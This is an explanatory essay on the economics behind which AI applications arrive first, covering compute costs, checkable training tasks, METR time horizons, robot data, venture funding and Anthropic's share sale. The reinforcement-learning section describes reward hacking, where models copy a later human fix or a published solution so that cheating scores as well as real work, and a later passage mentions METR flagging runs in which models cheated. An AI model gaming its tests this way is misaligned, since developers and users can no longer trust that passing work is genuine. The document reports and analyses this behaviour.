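For an application that runs on the device, either choice reduces N, the number of tasks, because fewer people will own a device that can run it. The capability of the models is less of an obstacle, since Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a gaming PC's graphics chip trail the leading models by a year or less. A developer can move the model to a data centre, but then has to pay for every answer, and users need an internet connection. The applications most likely to be held back are therefore those for people with cheap phones and poor internet access, such as an offline translator or a diagnostic aid for rural clinics.

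### The hardware lottery

Computing costs also affect which techniques researchers develop. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By the 1980s researchers had the basic method for training networks with many layers, but ordinary processors, which do a few calculations at a time, ran them too slowly to be useful. Graphics chips, designed for video games, do thousands of simple calculations at once, and training a neural network consists mostly of such calculations. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

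Hooker's example of a losing idea is the capsule network, a design meant to help image-recognition systems keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. Some of its operations run badly on graphics chips, so experiments with it are slow and expensive. A weakness in the argument is that nobody knows how well capsule networks would work on chips made for them, so we can't tell whether they lost because of the hardware or because the idea was bad.

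The advantage grows over time because chipmakers design for whatever already sells. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much that year as its raw computing power, which grew 2.6 times. Better software may account for part of that, but the industry is clearly getting better at running the applications it already has. An application that needs a different kind of model would have to beat existing applications on hardware designed for them.

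### Expensive applications that came early

Inference cost does not always decide which applications get built first. OpenAI released Sora without waiting for prices to fall, though cost affected how long the app lasted. The app had been giving each user 30 free videos a day, which at 10 seconds each would have cost a developer $30. A few weeks after the launch, as it began to sell extra videos to heavy users, the Sora team called the economics "currently completely unsustainable" in a message quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app*. OpenAI closed the app after about seven months.

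Many applications that would be cheap to run do not exist. Cai and colleagues found no AI tools for authorising, among other activities, although a model could read and approve an expense claim for about the price of a chat answer. New applications also spread to few new activities between 2022 and 2024, although at Epoch AI's rate the price of a fixed level of performance falls about 170-fold in two years. If price had been the main barrier, a fall that large should have opened up many more kinds of work, even allowing for the time it takes to build a product.

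Cost matters more for long agent tasks, where one job can use $88 of computing, than for chat-like uses. A fair test would be to follow jobs that today's best models can do but that few customers will pay for at current prices. If applications for those jobs appear within a year or so of cheaper models reaching the same level, cost was holding them back. If they don't, the obstacle is something else, perhaps the difficulty of checking the work.

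## Training data and results that can be checked

Programmers are numerous and well-paid customers, but code also suited AI for two other reasons. People had already published an enormous amount of it, and a computer can often test within minutes whether a new piece works. Plentiful data lowers the development cost (D) in the condition for building an application. Automatic tests lower the checking cost (C) and the expected cost of errors (E), and they also lower D because developers can train a model on the test results.

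### Why code was ready

The Stack v2, a collection of public code that the BigCode research project released in 2024, holds more than 3 billion files in over 600 programming and markup languages. Public projects also usually keep a history of their changes. For many bugs, this history includes the faulty version, a description of the problem, the human fix, and a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. A developer can restore the project to its state before the fix and give a model the same problem.

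IFP, an American think tank, argues that AI will succeed first in fields where people can easily turn knowledge into data and can quickly check solutions and put them to use. Much of programming and parts of mathematics fit this description. Particle physics fits it poorly because new data comes from slow, expensive accelerator experiments. Parts of biology were ready early because researchers had already collected the data. For example, AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures.

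The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in June 2025 that reinforcement learning had worked best for language models on tasks with a clear definition of success, such as coding and mathematics. Much of the progress at the time came from this kind of training. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from what the company did after the first round of training.

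### One round of training on a bug

Suppose an online shop's software charges for delivery twice when a customer changes their address. A training task based on this bug consists of the faulty program, an instruction to fix it, and two sets of tests. The first set fails now and should pass after the repair. The second set already passes and should still pass after the repair, to catch repairs that break something else.

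The model makes 64 separate attempts. In each, it reads files, edits the code, runs the program and stops. The scorer then runs both sets of tests and gives the attempt a score of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

Training compares the attempts with one another. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each attempt gets a signal:

signal = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

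If 4 of the 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. Each passing attempt gets a signal of about +3.9, and each failing attempt about −0.26. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the choices in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts slightly less likely. Some of the choices it strengthens were useless steps in an attempt that happened to pass, but the effects of strengthening them mostly cancel out over thousands of tasks.

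If a model attempts a task 64 times and every attempt fails, or every attempt passes, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing from the task. For an Epoch AI article, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. Several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2–3% of the time. At a 2% success rate, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 73%, but at 0.1% it is only 6%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

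This process is impractical when scoring is slow. Tests on a small program might take a minute, so a model can go through thousands of rounds in a training run. If the score depended on whether a drug helped patients or a company's strategy worked, one round would take years, and the developer would have replaced the model before the first results arrived.

Scoring can also cost too much. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that AI companies spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. If an expert charged $100 to mark each attempt, marking one round of 64 attempts would cost $6,400. A second language model can mark attempts against a written list of criteria for much less, but the first model will then learn to produce whatever the second scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake.

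The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about scorers that are easy to fool. A model can score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may search for a published solution, or find the human fix later in the project's history and copy it. Suppose two of the 64 attempts fix the bug honestly and two copy the answer. All four get the same score, so training strengthens the cheating as much as the skill. Developers can hide the later history and block the search, but the interviewees said making a scorer robust takes many iterations.

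Passing the tests, even without cheating, is only partial evidence of good work. Many different repairs can pass the same tests, and some leave the program harder to maintain. A model trained only on test results gets no reward for choosing the better design.

### The trade in training environments

AI companies buy many of these tasks from outside suppliers. These include specialised start-ups and older data companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to supply mainly human-labelled examples and can quickly find experts to write tasks. AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Some makers of business software have partnered with AI companies and probably help to build environments around their own products. Other companies resist, such as Amazon, which has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent.

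Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though software tasks occasionally reach $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Many contracts are worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a quarter.

Estimates of total spending on environments differ widely. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* called Anthropic the largest buyer but put its spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, and predicted that AI companies' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold rise would leave Anthropic below $500 million. Both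 figures may be right, since the first is for a plan and the second covers only suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both are small compared with the roughly $19 billion OpenAI expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Mathematics and code came first. Barber and Denain found that coding was still a major source of demand, and that office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making spreadsheets, had become a major area of growth. One founder said that AI companies look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and office work is both. Demand therefore affects which fields become easy to train on, because nobody had a large set of automatically scored office tasks, such as expense reports, until AI companies were willing to pay for one.

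A thousand tasks for training the imaginary outbreak monitor would cost between $200,000 and $2 million, a small part of its $25 million development cost. Building the scorer would be harder, because it needs past weeks of clinic data for which someone later established whether there was an outbreak. Such weeks are rare, and some outbreaks go unrecorded. A developer could add simulated outbreaks, but the monitor might then learn to recognise the simulation.

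### How long a task models can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, though models usually finish much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

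METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and records their times. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

odds of success = e^(β × log₂(h / t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β measures how strongly length predicts failure. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model therefore has an 80% chance of success on tasks about a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

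METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to other kinds of work. For software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models in early 2025 had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks explain part of the gap, as they were involved in 75% of the failures the paper examined on one benchmark.

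Driving was the only physical activity in the comparison, and Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its time horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR used a different method for driving, so the growth rates are easier to compare than the horizons. Most of the other estimates are noisy too, because METR often had only a model's overall score and had to assume a value for β. The benchmarks also favour AI, because people build them from tasks that are easy to run and score, and companies can train models on similar tasks.

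Horizons on software tasks have since grown a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's estimates for models released up to April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reached about 17.4 hours. METR had few tasks that long and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At 80% reliability, the Mythos figure falls to 3.1 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

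METR published its newest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

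The same models did badly on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We would expect these results if training works best on checkable results, but two tests are weak evidence, and METR's staff may have demanding or unusual tastes in evaluations.

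Some of the software results may also overstate what the models can do. METR found that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based horizons with those OpenAI and Google report from their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real projects depend on earlier conversations and knowledge that nobody wrote down, whereas METR's tasks include everything needed to do them.

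The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could plausibly be 2.3 times longer or shorter. Progress can also be uneven even when the doubling time is constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

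### Robots have too little data

Anyone can see whether a robot has made a bed, so the result is easy to check. But training data is harder to get than it was for code, which people publish, because hardly anyone records the forces and finger movements involved in tucking in a sheet.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that a person would need 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced a robot model trained on 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings of real objects being handled. The company was adding 10,000 hours a week, and at that rate it would take many centuries to reach 100,000 years. An hour of reading and an hour of handling objects are not equivalent, so robots may need far less data, but nobody knows how much less.

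Figure's home trials suggest that training data matters a lot, since its robots finished far more chores with a model trained on the company's data on human behaviour than with one trained without it.

Companies are trying several ways to collect more robot training data. They pay people to steer robots by remote control, which produces accurate recordings but takes an hour of labour for every hour of data. The headset operators behind 1X's home robot can produce such recordings while customers pay for the service. Videos of people doing chores are more plentiful, but they don't show how hard a hand is gripping, and human hands differ from a robot's. Simulation is cheap and works well for walking and balancing, but less well for cloth, food and cables, whose behaviour is hard to calculate.

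Reinforcement learning on real robots is slow even when scoring is easy. Sixty-four attempts at making a bed, at ten minutes each, would take one robot almost 11 hours, and someone would have to unmake the bed after every success. For a coding task, the developer can run 64 copies of the program at the same time and delete them afterwards.

Having a lot of training data may not be enough for fast progress. Tesla can collect driving data from its customers' cars on a scale that no maker of household robots can match, yet its software improved more slowly than anything else in METR's comparison. Serious driving errors are rare, so engineers need a huge number of miles of driving to find out whether a new version is safer. The software also has to run on a computer in the car, which limits the size of the model. METR's results can't show which of these slowed Tesla more.

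### Mathematics as a test case

AI for coding had plentiful data, automatic tests and rich customers, so we can't tell from its early arrival which of them mattered most. Mathematics is more informative because it has so few customers. The United States employs only a few thousand mathematicians, compared with well over a million software developers. If demand alone set the order, AI for research mathematics should have come late.

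In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In the same month Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. A month later, Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The work took 24 days and exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

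A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program goes through the steps and accepts or rejects the proof, so nobody has to trust or even understand its author. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

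An automatic checker also makes it worthwhile to try things that usually fail. Suppose each attempt to prove a theorem has a 0.1% chance of success. With 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to read thousands of wrong proofs to find a correct one.

Mathematics also shows that a good checker can make up for a shortage of training data. People had written far fewer formal proofs than computer programs, so there were few examples to learn from. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, produced new examples by trying to prove or disprove millions of problems, and it learned from every proof that the checker accepted. But its models had also been trained on a great deal of ordinary mathematical writing, so its success does not show that a checker is enough on its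 own.

Prestige helps to explain why AI companies chose famous theorems over obscure ones, but not why theorems came before cures for diseases. A solution to a famous problem attracts researchers, investors and newspaper coverage, and AI companies clearly care about the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would bring at least as much prestige and far more money, but a drug needs years of clinical trials.

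AI companies may also have pursued mathematics because it is useful for training. Most problems require only a question and an answer that a program can check, with no simulated software. If practice at mathematics makes a model better at reasoning in general, a company can recover the cost from customers who don't use the model for mathematics. This probably explains much of the early investment. It is a weaker explanation for the recent work, since one founder told Barber and Denain that skill at mathematics transfers less well to other tasks, and another interviewee thought that mathematics might be a shrinking share of training. This explanation still depends on checkability, because mathematics is good training material largely because its answers are easy to check.

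Management is nearly the reverse of mathematics, which came early despite little direct demand. There is a lot of demand for management, one of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, but it remains mostly human work. The benchmarks in METR's comparison hardly test its main skills, and it may take years to learn whether a decision was good. Two fields are too few to settle the question, and managers also do things that a model can't, such as taking legal responsibility. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that customers' spending alone determines which applications get built first.

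This evidence is strongest for capabilities. Demand matters more for applications, because a company has to fit the tool to its users and recover the cost from them. OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for theorems with money they had raised or earned elsewhere, but a start-up selling software only to mathematicians could not.

### The cost of automating and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues turn the importance of checking into an economic model. Each task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify, and the two change at different speeds. The cost to automate is

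c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

H is the complexity of the task, K is computing power, A is public knowledge, and P is the private data that a firm holds about it. More computing or more data makes automation cheaper. A household robot has a high c_A because A and P are small. The cost to verify is

c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. The delay can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. It counts as a cost even if the expert spends only an hour on the review, because the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known.

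A firm automates a task when c_A is below the human wage. It can afford to check the result when c_H is below some budget, B. These two thresholds produce four zones, shown here with examples.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe Industrial Zone: fixing a bug in well-tested software | Runaway Risk Zone: writing a five-year business strategy |
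| **A person is cheaper than AI** | Human Artisan Zone: making a bed | Pure Tacit Zone: leading a peace negotiation |

As computing power grows, tasks move from the lower row to the upper one. Nothing similar moves them to the left, because the supply of experts grows slowly and could even shrink. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it at a constant rate, so S settles at the amount of practice divided by the rate of loss. If AI halves the amount of practice junior workers get, S eventually halves too, and the cost of checking doubles at any given wage. Catalini and colleagues suggest replacing the lost practice with simulated practice. Experts also write down what they know as they check AI's work, and this becomes training data that makes their own jobs easier to automate.

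Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm can profit from using AI in the Runaway Risk Zone, even though it can't tell whether the work is any good, because it pays for only part of the harm. Suppose $1 spent on checking prevents $3 of damage, but the firm would bear only 20% of that damage. Checking saves the firm 60 cents and costs it a dollar, so it doesn't check. Careful firms also produce tools and knowledge that competitors can use for free. If buyers can't tell whether work has been checked, the cheaper unchecked work may drive checked work out of the market.

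The model measures the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

where L is the amount of work that AI agents do, s is the share that people can reliably check, and τ is how closely the agents follow human intentions, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 jobs, 80% of them checkable, and τ at 0.9, X is 20. If the number of jobs triples and the checkable share falls to 60%, X rises to 120, although the agents are no worse than before. Catalini and colleagues conclude that governments should make firms liable for more of the damage, which would raise the amount they are willing to spend on checking.

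### Can AI do the checking?

The gloomy part of the model depends on work remaining hard to check. Computer-checked mathematics shows that checking can become much easier. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups was among the hardest for people to check, and AI agents translated it into a form that a program can check. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that proofs and protein structures are easy to verify, and they expect better monitoring tools to make other work easier to verify too. The disagreement is therefore about how much other work can be made easy to check. A developer can write automatic tests for some requirements, such as "no customer pays twice", but nobody knows how to write one for whether a strategy is wise.

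The model also makes human checking scarce partly by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, for instance as an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count it as ordinary work that AI can do, so people are left with only the part that machines can't measure. This leaves open how large that part will be, and how much the Runaway Risk Zone matters depends on its size.

They allow for AI that checks other AI, but expect it to create false confidence because the two systems may share blind spots. The size of this effect is an assumption in the model. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong. A checker that catches 90% of those errors leaves 1% of jobs wrong. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and catches only 40%, 6% remain wrong. This is still better than no checking, but false confidence does damage if the firm believes the 1% figure and, for example, dismisses a human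 reviewer who would have caught 80% of the errors and left 2% of jobs wrong.

METR already uses language models and keyword searches, alongside manual checks, to flag test runs in which a model may have cheated. The AI reduces the work of finding these runs, and several people then review them and make the final decision. This works because cheating often leaves traces that a reviewer can confirm. The philosophical arguments in METR's latest tests provided no such evidence to check, and the models were worse than people at judging them.

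Firms may also be more careful than the model implies. A company that uses an AI agent to repair its own payment system loses money if the repair fails, so it has a reason to pay for tests and reviewers. Companies have less reason to do so when the harm falls on someone else and appears much later, such as when attackers find a security flaw in a supplier's software two years after the sale.

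## What investors will fund

Investors value a dollar earned next year more than one earned in 12 years, but the condition for building an application counts them equally. Someone has to pay the development cost (D) before the first sale, and cannot use that money for anything else until the product earns it back. Many start-ups get the money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and hope to sell them later for far more.

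### How a venture fund chooses

A venture fund usually lasts about ten years. Pension funds, universities and other investors promise the money at the start. The managers spend the first few years choosing companies to invest in, and later sell the fund's shares through takeovers or stock-market listings. They return the proceeds to the investors, typically keeping about a fifth of the profit. They start raising their next fund after three or four years, so it helps them if some of their companies have visibly gained value by then.

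Most companies in a fund return little or nothing, so the fund depends on a few large winners. Suppose a fund puts $20 million into each of 25 companies and wants to turn that $500 million into $1.5 billion. If two or three succeed, each has to return roughly $600 million. The imaginary outbreak monitor could not do this even with 3,000 subscribing districts instead of 300. Its net gain would be $74 million, almost three times its development cost. That would make it a good business for a patient owner, but the gain would be too small for the fund.

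Investors care about how long they must wait for a return as well as its size. Suppose a software company and a materials company each need $20 million from a fund now. Each has a one-in-ten chance of bringing the fund $600 million and is otherwise worthless. They differ only in that the fund can sell the software company after four years and the materials company after 12.

| | Software company | Materials company |
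|---|---|---|
| Cost today | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected value at sale | $60 million | $60 million |
| Wait | 4 years | 12 years |
| Expected return per year | 32% | 10% |
| Value today if the investor requires 20% a year | $28.9 million | $6.7 million |
| Value today if the investor requires 5% a year | $49.4 million | $33.4 million |

An investor who requires a 20% annual return backs only the software company, while one who accepts 5% backs both. The fund would also close before anyone knew whether the material worked, so its managers would have to sell their shares in the materials company before then.

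A cheap early test can make the slow project worth funding. Suppose a $2 million experiment in the first few months shows whether the material will succeed. The fund then spends the other $18 million only if it will, a one-in-ten chance, so the expected cost drops from $20 million to $3.8 million. That is less than the $6.7 million the project is still worth today, so the fund should back it despite the 12-year wait.

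*Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* (Lerner and Nanda, 2020) argues that only a very narrow band of technologies meets the needs of venture investors. Software usually does, because a small team can put a rough version in front of customers within months, and investors can pay in stages and stop if the results disappoint. A new way of making fuel or cement fits badly, because the company may have to build a plant to find out whether the process works at full scale. Lerner and Nanda also worry that a fairly small number of investors control much of the money for radical new technology, so if they share a blind spot, a whole field can go without funding.

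Some AI applications take much longer to prove than others. Investors in a code-repair assistant would learn within weeks whether programmers keep its changes, while investors in an outbreak monitor might wait years for an outbreak to test it.

Slow projects are also vulnerable when money is short. *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) found that during recessions venture capitalists shift towards less innovative companies that are closer to making a profit. Venture capitalists find it harder to raise new money then, and the struggling companies they have already invested in need more of it.

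### Evidence from cancer research

It is hard to show that investors neglect slow projects, because unfunded projects leave few records, and a lack of customers or good ideas could explain their absence equally well. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) addresses this problem by using cancer patients' survival time to predict how long a drug will take to reach the market. A company that wants approval for a cancer drug usually has to show that patients live longer with it, so the trial takes many years if patients already survive that long. Survival time can therefore be used even for types of drug that nobody has tried to develop.

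Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how large the difference can be. A private company funded one, which tested a treatment for cancer that had spread. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The US National Cancer Institute funded the other, which tested a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years.

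Budish and colleagues matched cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for each cancer type and stage. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, about 10% of whom survived for five years. Only about 6,000 enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70% of whom survived that long. More than 17,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had come back, while only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life lost at each stage hardly changed the pattern.

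There are two innocent explanations. Scientists may have fewer promising ideas for treating early cancers, and even a funder who cared only about patients would prefer a quick result to a slow one.

Budish and colleagues tested whether a shortage of ideas for early treatment could explain why cancers with longer survival generally get less research. They looked at blood cancers such as leukaemia, where regulators accept surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival. This lets companies finish a trial quickly even if patients live for a long time. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. A shortage of ideas is therefore unlikely to explain the general pattern, unless blood cancers happen to offer unusually good ideas for early treatment.

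For the second, they compared public and private funders. Both funded fewer trials when patients survived longer, but the drop was significantly steeper for private funders. All six cancer-prevention technologies that US regulators had approved relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials.

They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life to these delays, or $89 billion if each year of life is valued at $100,000. The estimate is rough because it uses the blood cancers to predict how much research other cancers would have received if their trials had been shorter.

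Companies may neglect slow drugs because they are too impatient, or because of how patents work. A US patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies almost always file before trials begin, so a long trial uses up protected years. In the model that Budish and colleagues built, a company with normal patience earns monopoly profits for only part of a drug's useful life:

share = 1 − d^(20 − t)

Here t is the number of years from invention to sale, and d is what a benefit one year away is worth today, allowing for the chance that a better drug replaces this one. Later years count for less in both the share and the useful life. If d is 0.95, the share is 58% for a drug that takes three years to reach the market and 10% for one that takes 18 years. If the company is also impatient and discounts each year by a further 5%, the shares fall to 36% and 4%. The study could not determine whether patents or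 impatience mattered more.

The patent problem applies less to AI software, which companies rarely protect with drug-style patents and can often release within months. But competition may have a similar effect. At the rate Epoch AI reports, the price of matching a given level of performance falls about 13-fold in a year. A company with a lead will want products that earn money before its rivals catch up, and three years of trials could use up that lead.

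The findings apply most directly to AI in medicine. AI can shorten the search for a drug, but a survival trial still takes just as long. A company that designs drugs with AI therefore has the same reason as any other drug company to work on treatments for advanced cancer rather than prevention.

Surrogate endpoints also resemble the automatic tests that made code attractive to AI companies, since both give a quick result in place of a slow one and both can mislead. A treatment may lower the level of a protein associated with prostate cancer without helping anyone live longer, just as a model may pass a program's tests without properly fixing the bug. A surrogate for the outbreak monitor could be how many days earlier it would have detected past flu seasons. If investors trusted that measure, they would not have to wait for the next epidemic to judge the monitor.

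### Where the money went in 2025

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies at $344.7 billion in 2025, up 127.5% from 2024. The total includes venture capital and similar deals but excludes takeovers and stock-market listings. The table shows selected categories.

| Category | Investment in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 41.6% |
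| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9.2% |
| Medicine and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3.4% |
| Pharmaceuticals | $10.6 billion | 3.1% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | $8.4 billion | 2.4% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2.3% |
| Robotics | $7.8 billion | 2.3% |
| Biotechnology | $4.8 billion | 1.4% |
| Coding tools | no separate category | – |
| Tools for AI safety | no separate category | – |

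A few deals account for much of the money. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was larger than the combined total for medicine, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity and robotics. Of about 5,500 deals that year, only 28 exceeded $1 billion. Companies in California received $218 billion, or 63% of the world total.

Most of the spending on coding tools is hard to see in these categories. Anysphere, which makes the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025, nearly half as much as all of biotechnology received. It could reasonably be counted under agents or infrastructure. Claude Code has no separate entry because Anthropic builds it with money that investors put into the whole company. Google's $2.4 billion deal with Windsurf, another coding start-up, consisted of licence fees and hiring, so it may not count as investment.

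Spending on AI safety is even harder to find. The largest category includes "governance", but the total doesn't show how much went to it. Individual deals suggest the amount is small. For example, Goodfire, a start-up that develops tools for examining how models work internally, raised $50 million in April 2025, or about 0.03% of the category. AI companies also pay for safety research from their general budgets.

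At least $36 billion of the total falls outside the report's 25 categories. The data also leaves out government funds. Stanford HAI estimates that such funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The categories group companies by market rather than by their effect on risk. Cybersecurity investment, for example, can pay for software that repairs flaws or for software that finds them, and attackers can also use the second kind.

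The largest category is mainly money for companies that have not committed to any one application. A venture fund that backs a medical start-up has chosen medicine, while investors in OpenAI or Anthropic let the company decide what to build. This gives a few developers a lot of influence over which applications get built first, so the pressures on them matter.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a base offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. That is about seven times the private investment in AI for medicine and healthcare in 2025. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

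That valuation was about 26 times the company's annualized revenue for its latest quarter. Investors would pay so much only if they expected revenue to keep growing fast. Revenue had grown 12-fold in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) called the 45% rise in the third quarter of 2026 "not good growth".

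Anthropic is so large that it has little financial reason to build small products. A security tool that earned $100 million a year would be a great success for most start-ups, but it would add only 0.15% to Anthropic's revenue. The company might still build the tool for other reasons, such as to attract customers or because its staff think it matters.

Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, read all of Anthropic's prospectus and concluded that the core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety, and notes that it would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A prospectus is imperfect evidence of a company's priorities, because lawyers write it partly to prevent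 lawsuits and it has to reassure investors. But the emphasis on AI that builds AI is still informative. The developer is the first customer for that application, so it can invest without waiting for outside demand.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance profit against a public purpose. Anthropic states in its filing that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that it must balance this with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This legally allows directors to accept lower profits, but does not specify how much profit to give up.

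In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses the sale of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation can take such doubts into account.

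Anthropic also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's performance. The trust elects three of the seven directors. The other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but a committee the founders are likely to control must approve the choice. The trust can therefore remove some directors who ignore the mission, but perhaps not a majority, and it has no say in everyday product decisions.

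Ordinary shareholders have little power to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that they would need to hold 10% of a defined group of voting shares for at least a year and throughout any lawsuit. On the first day of trading, 10% of all the shares would have cost about $175 billion. Meeting the actual threshold would cost less, since some shares carry no vote, but almost no one could afford it.

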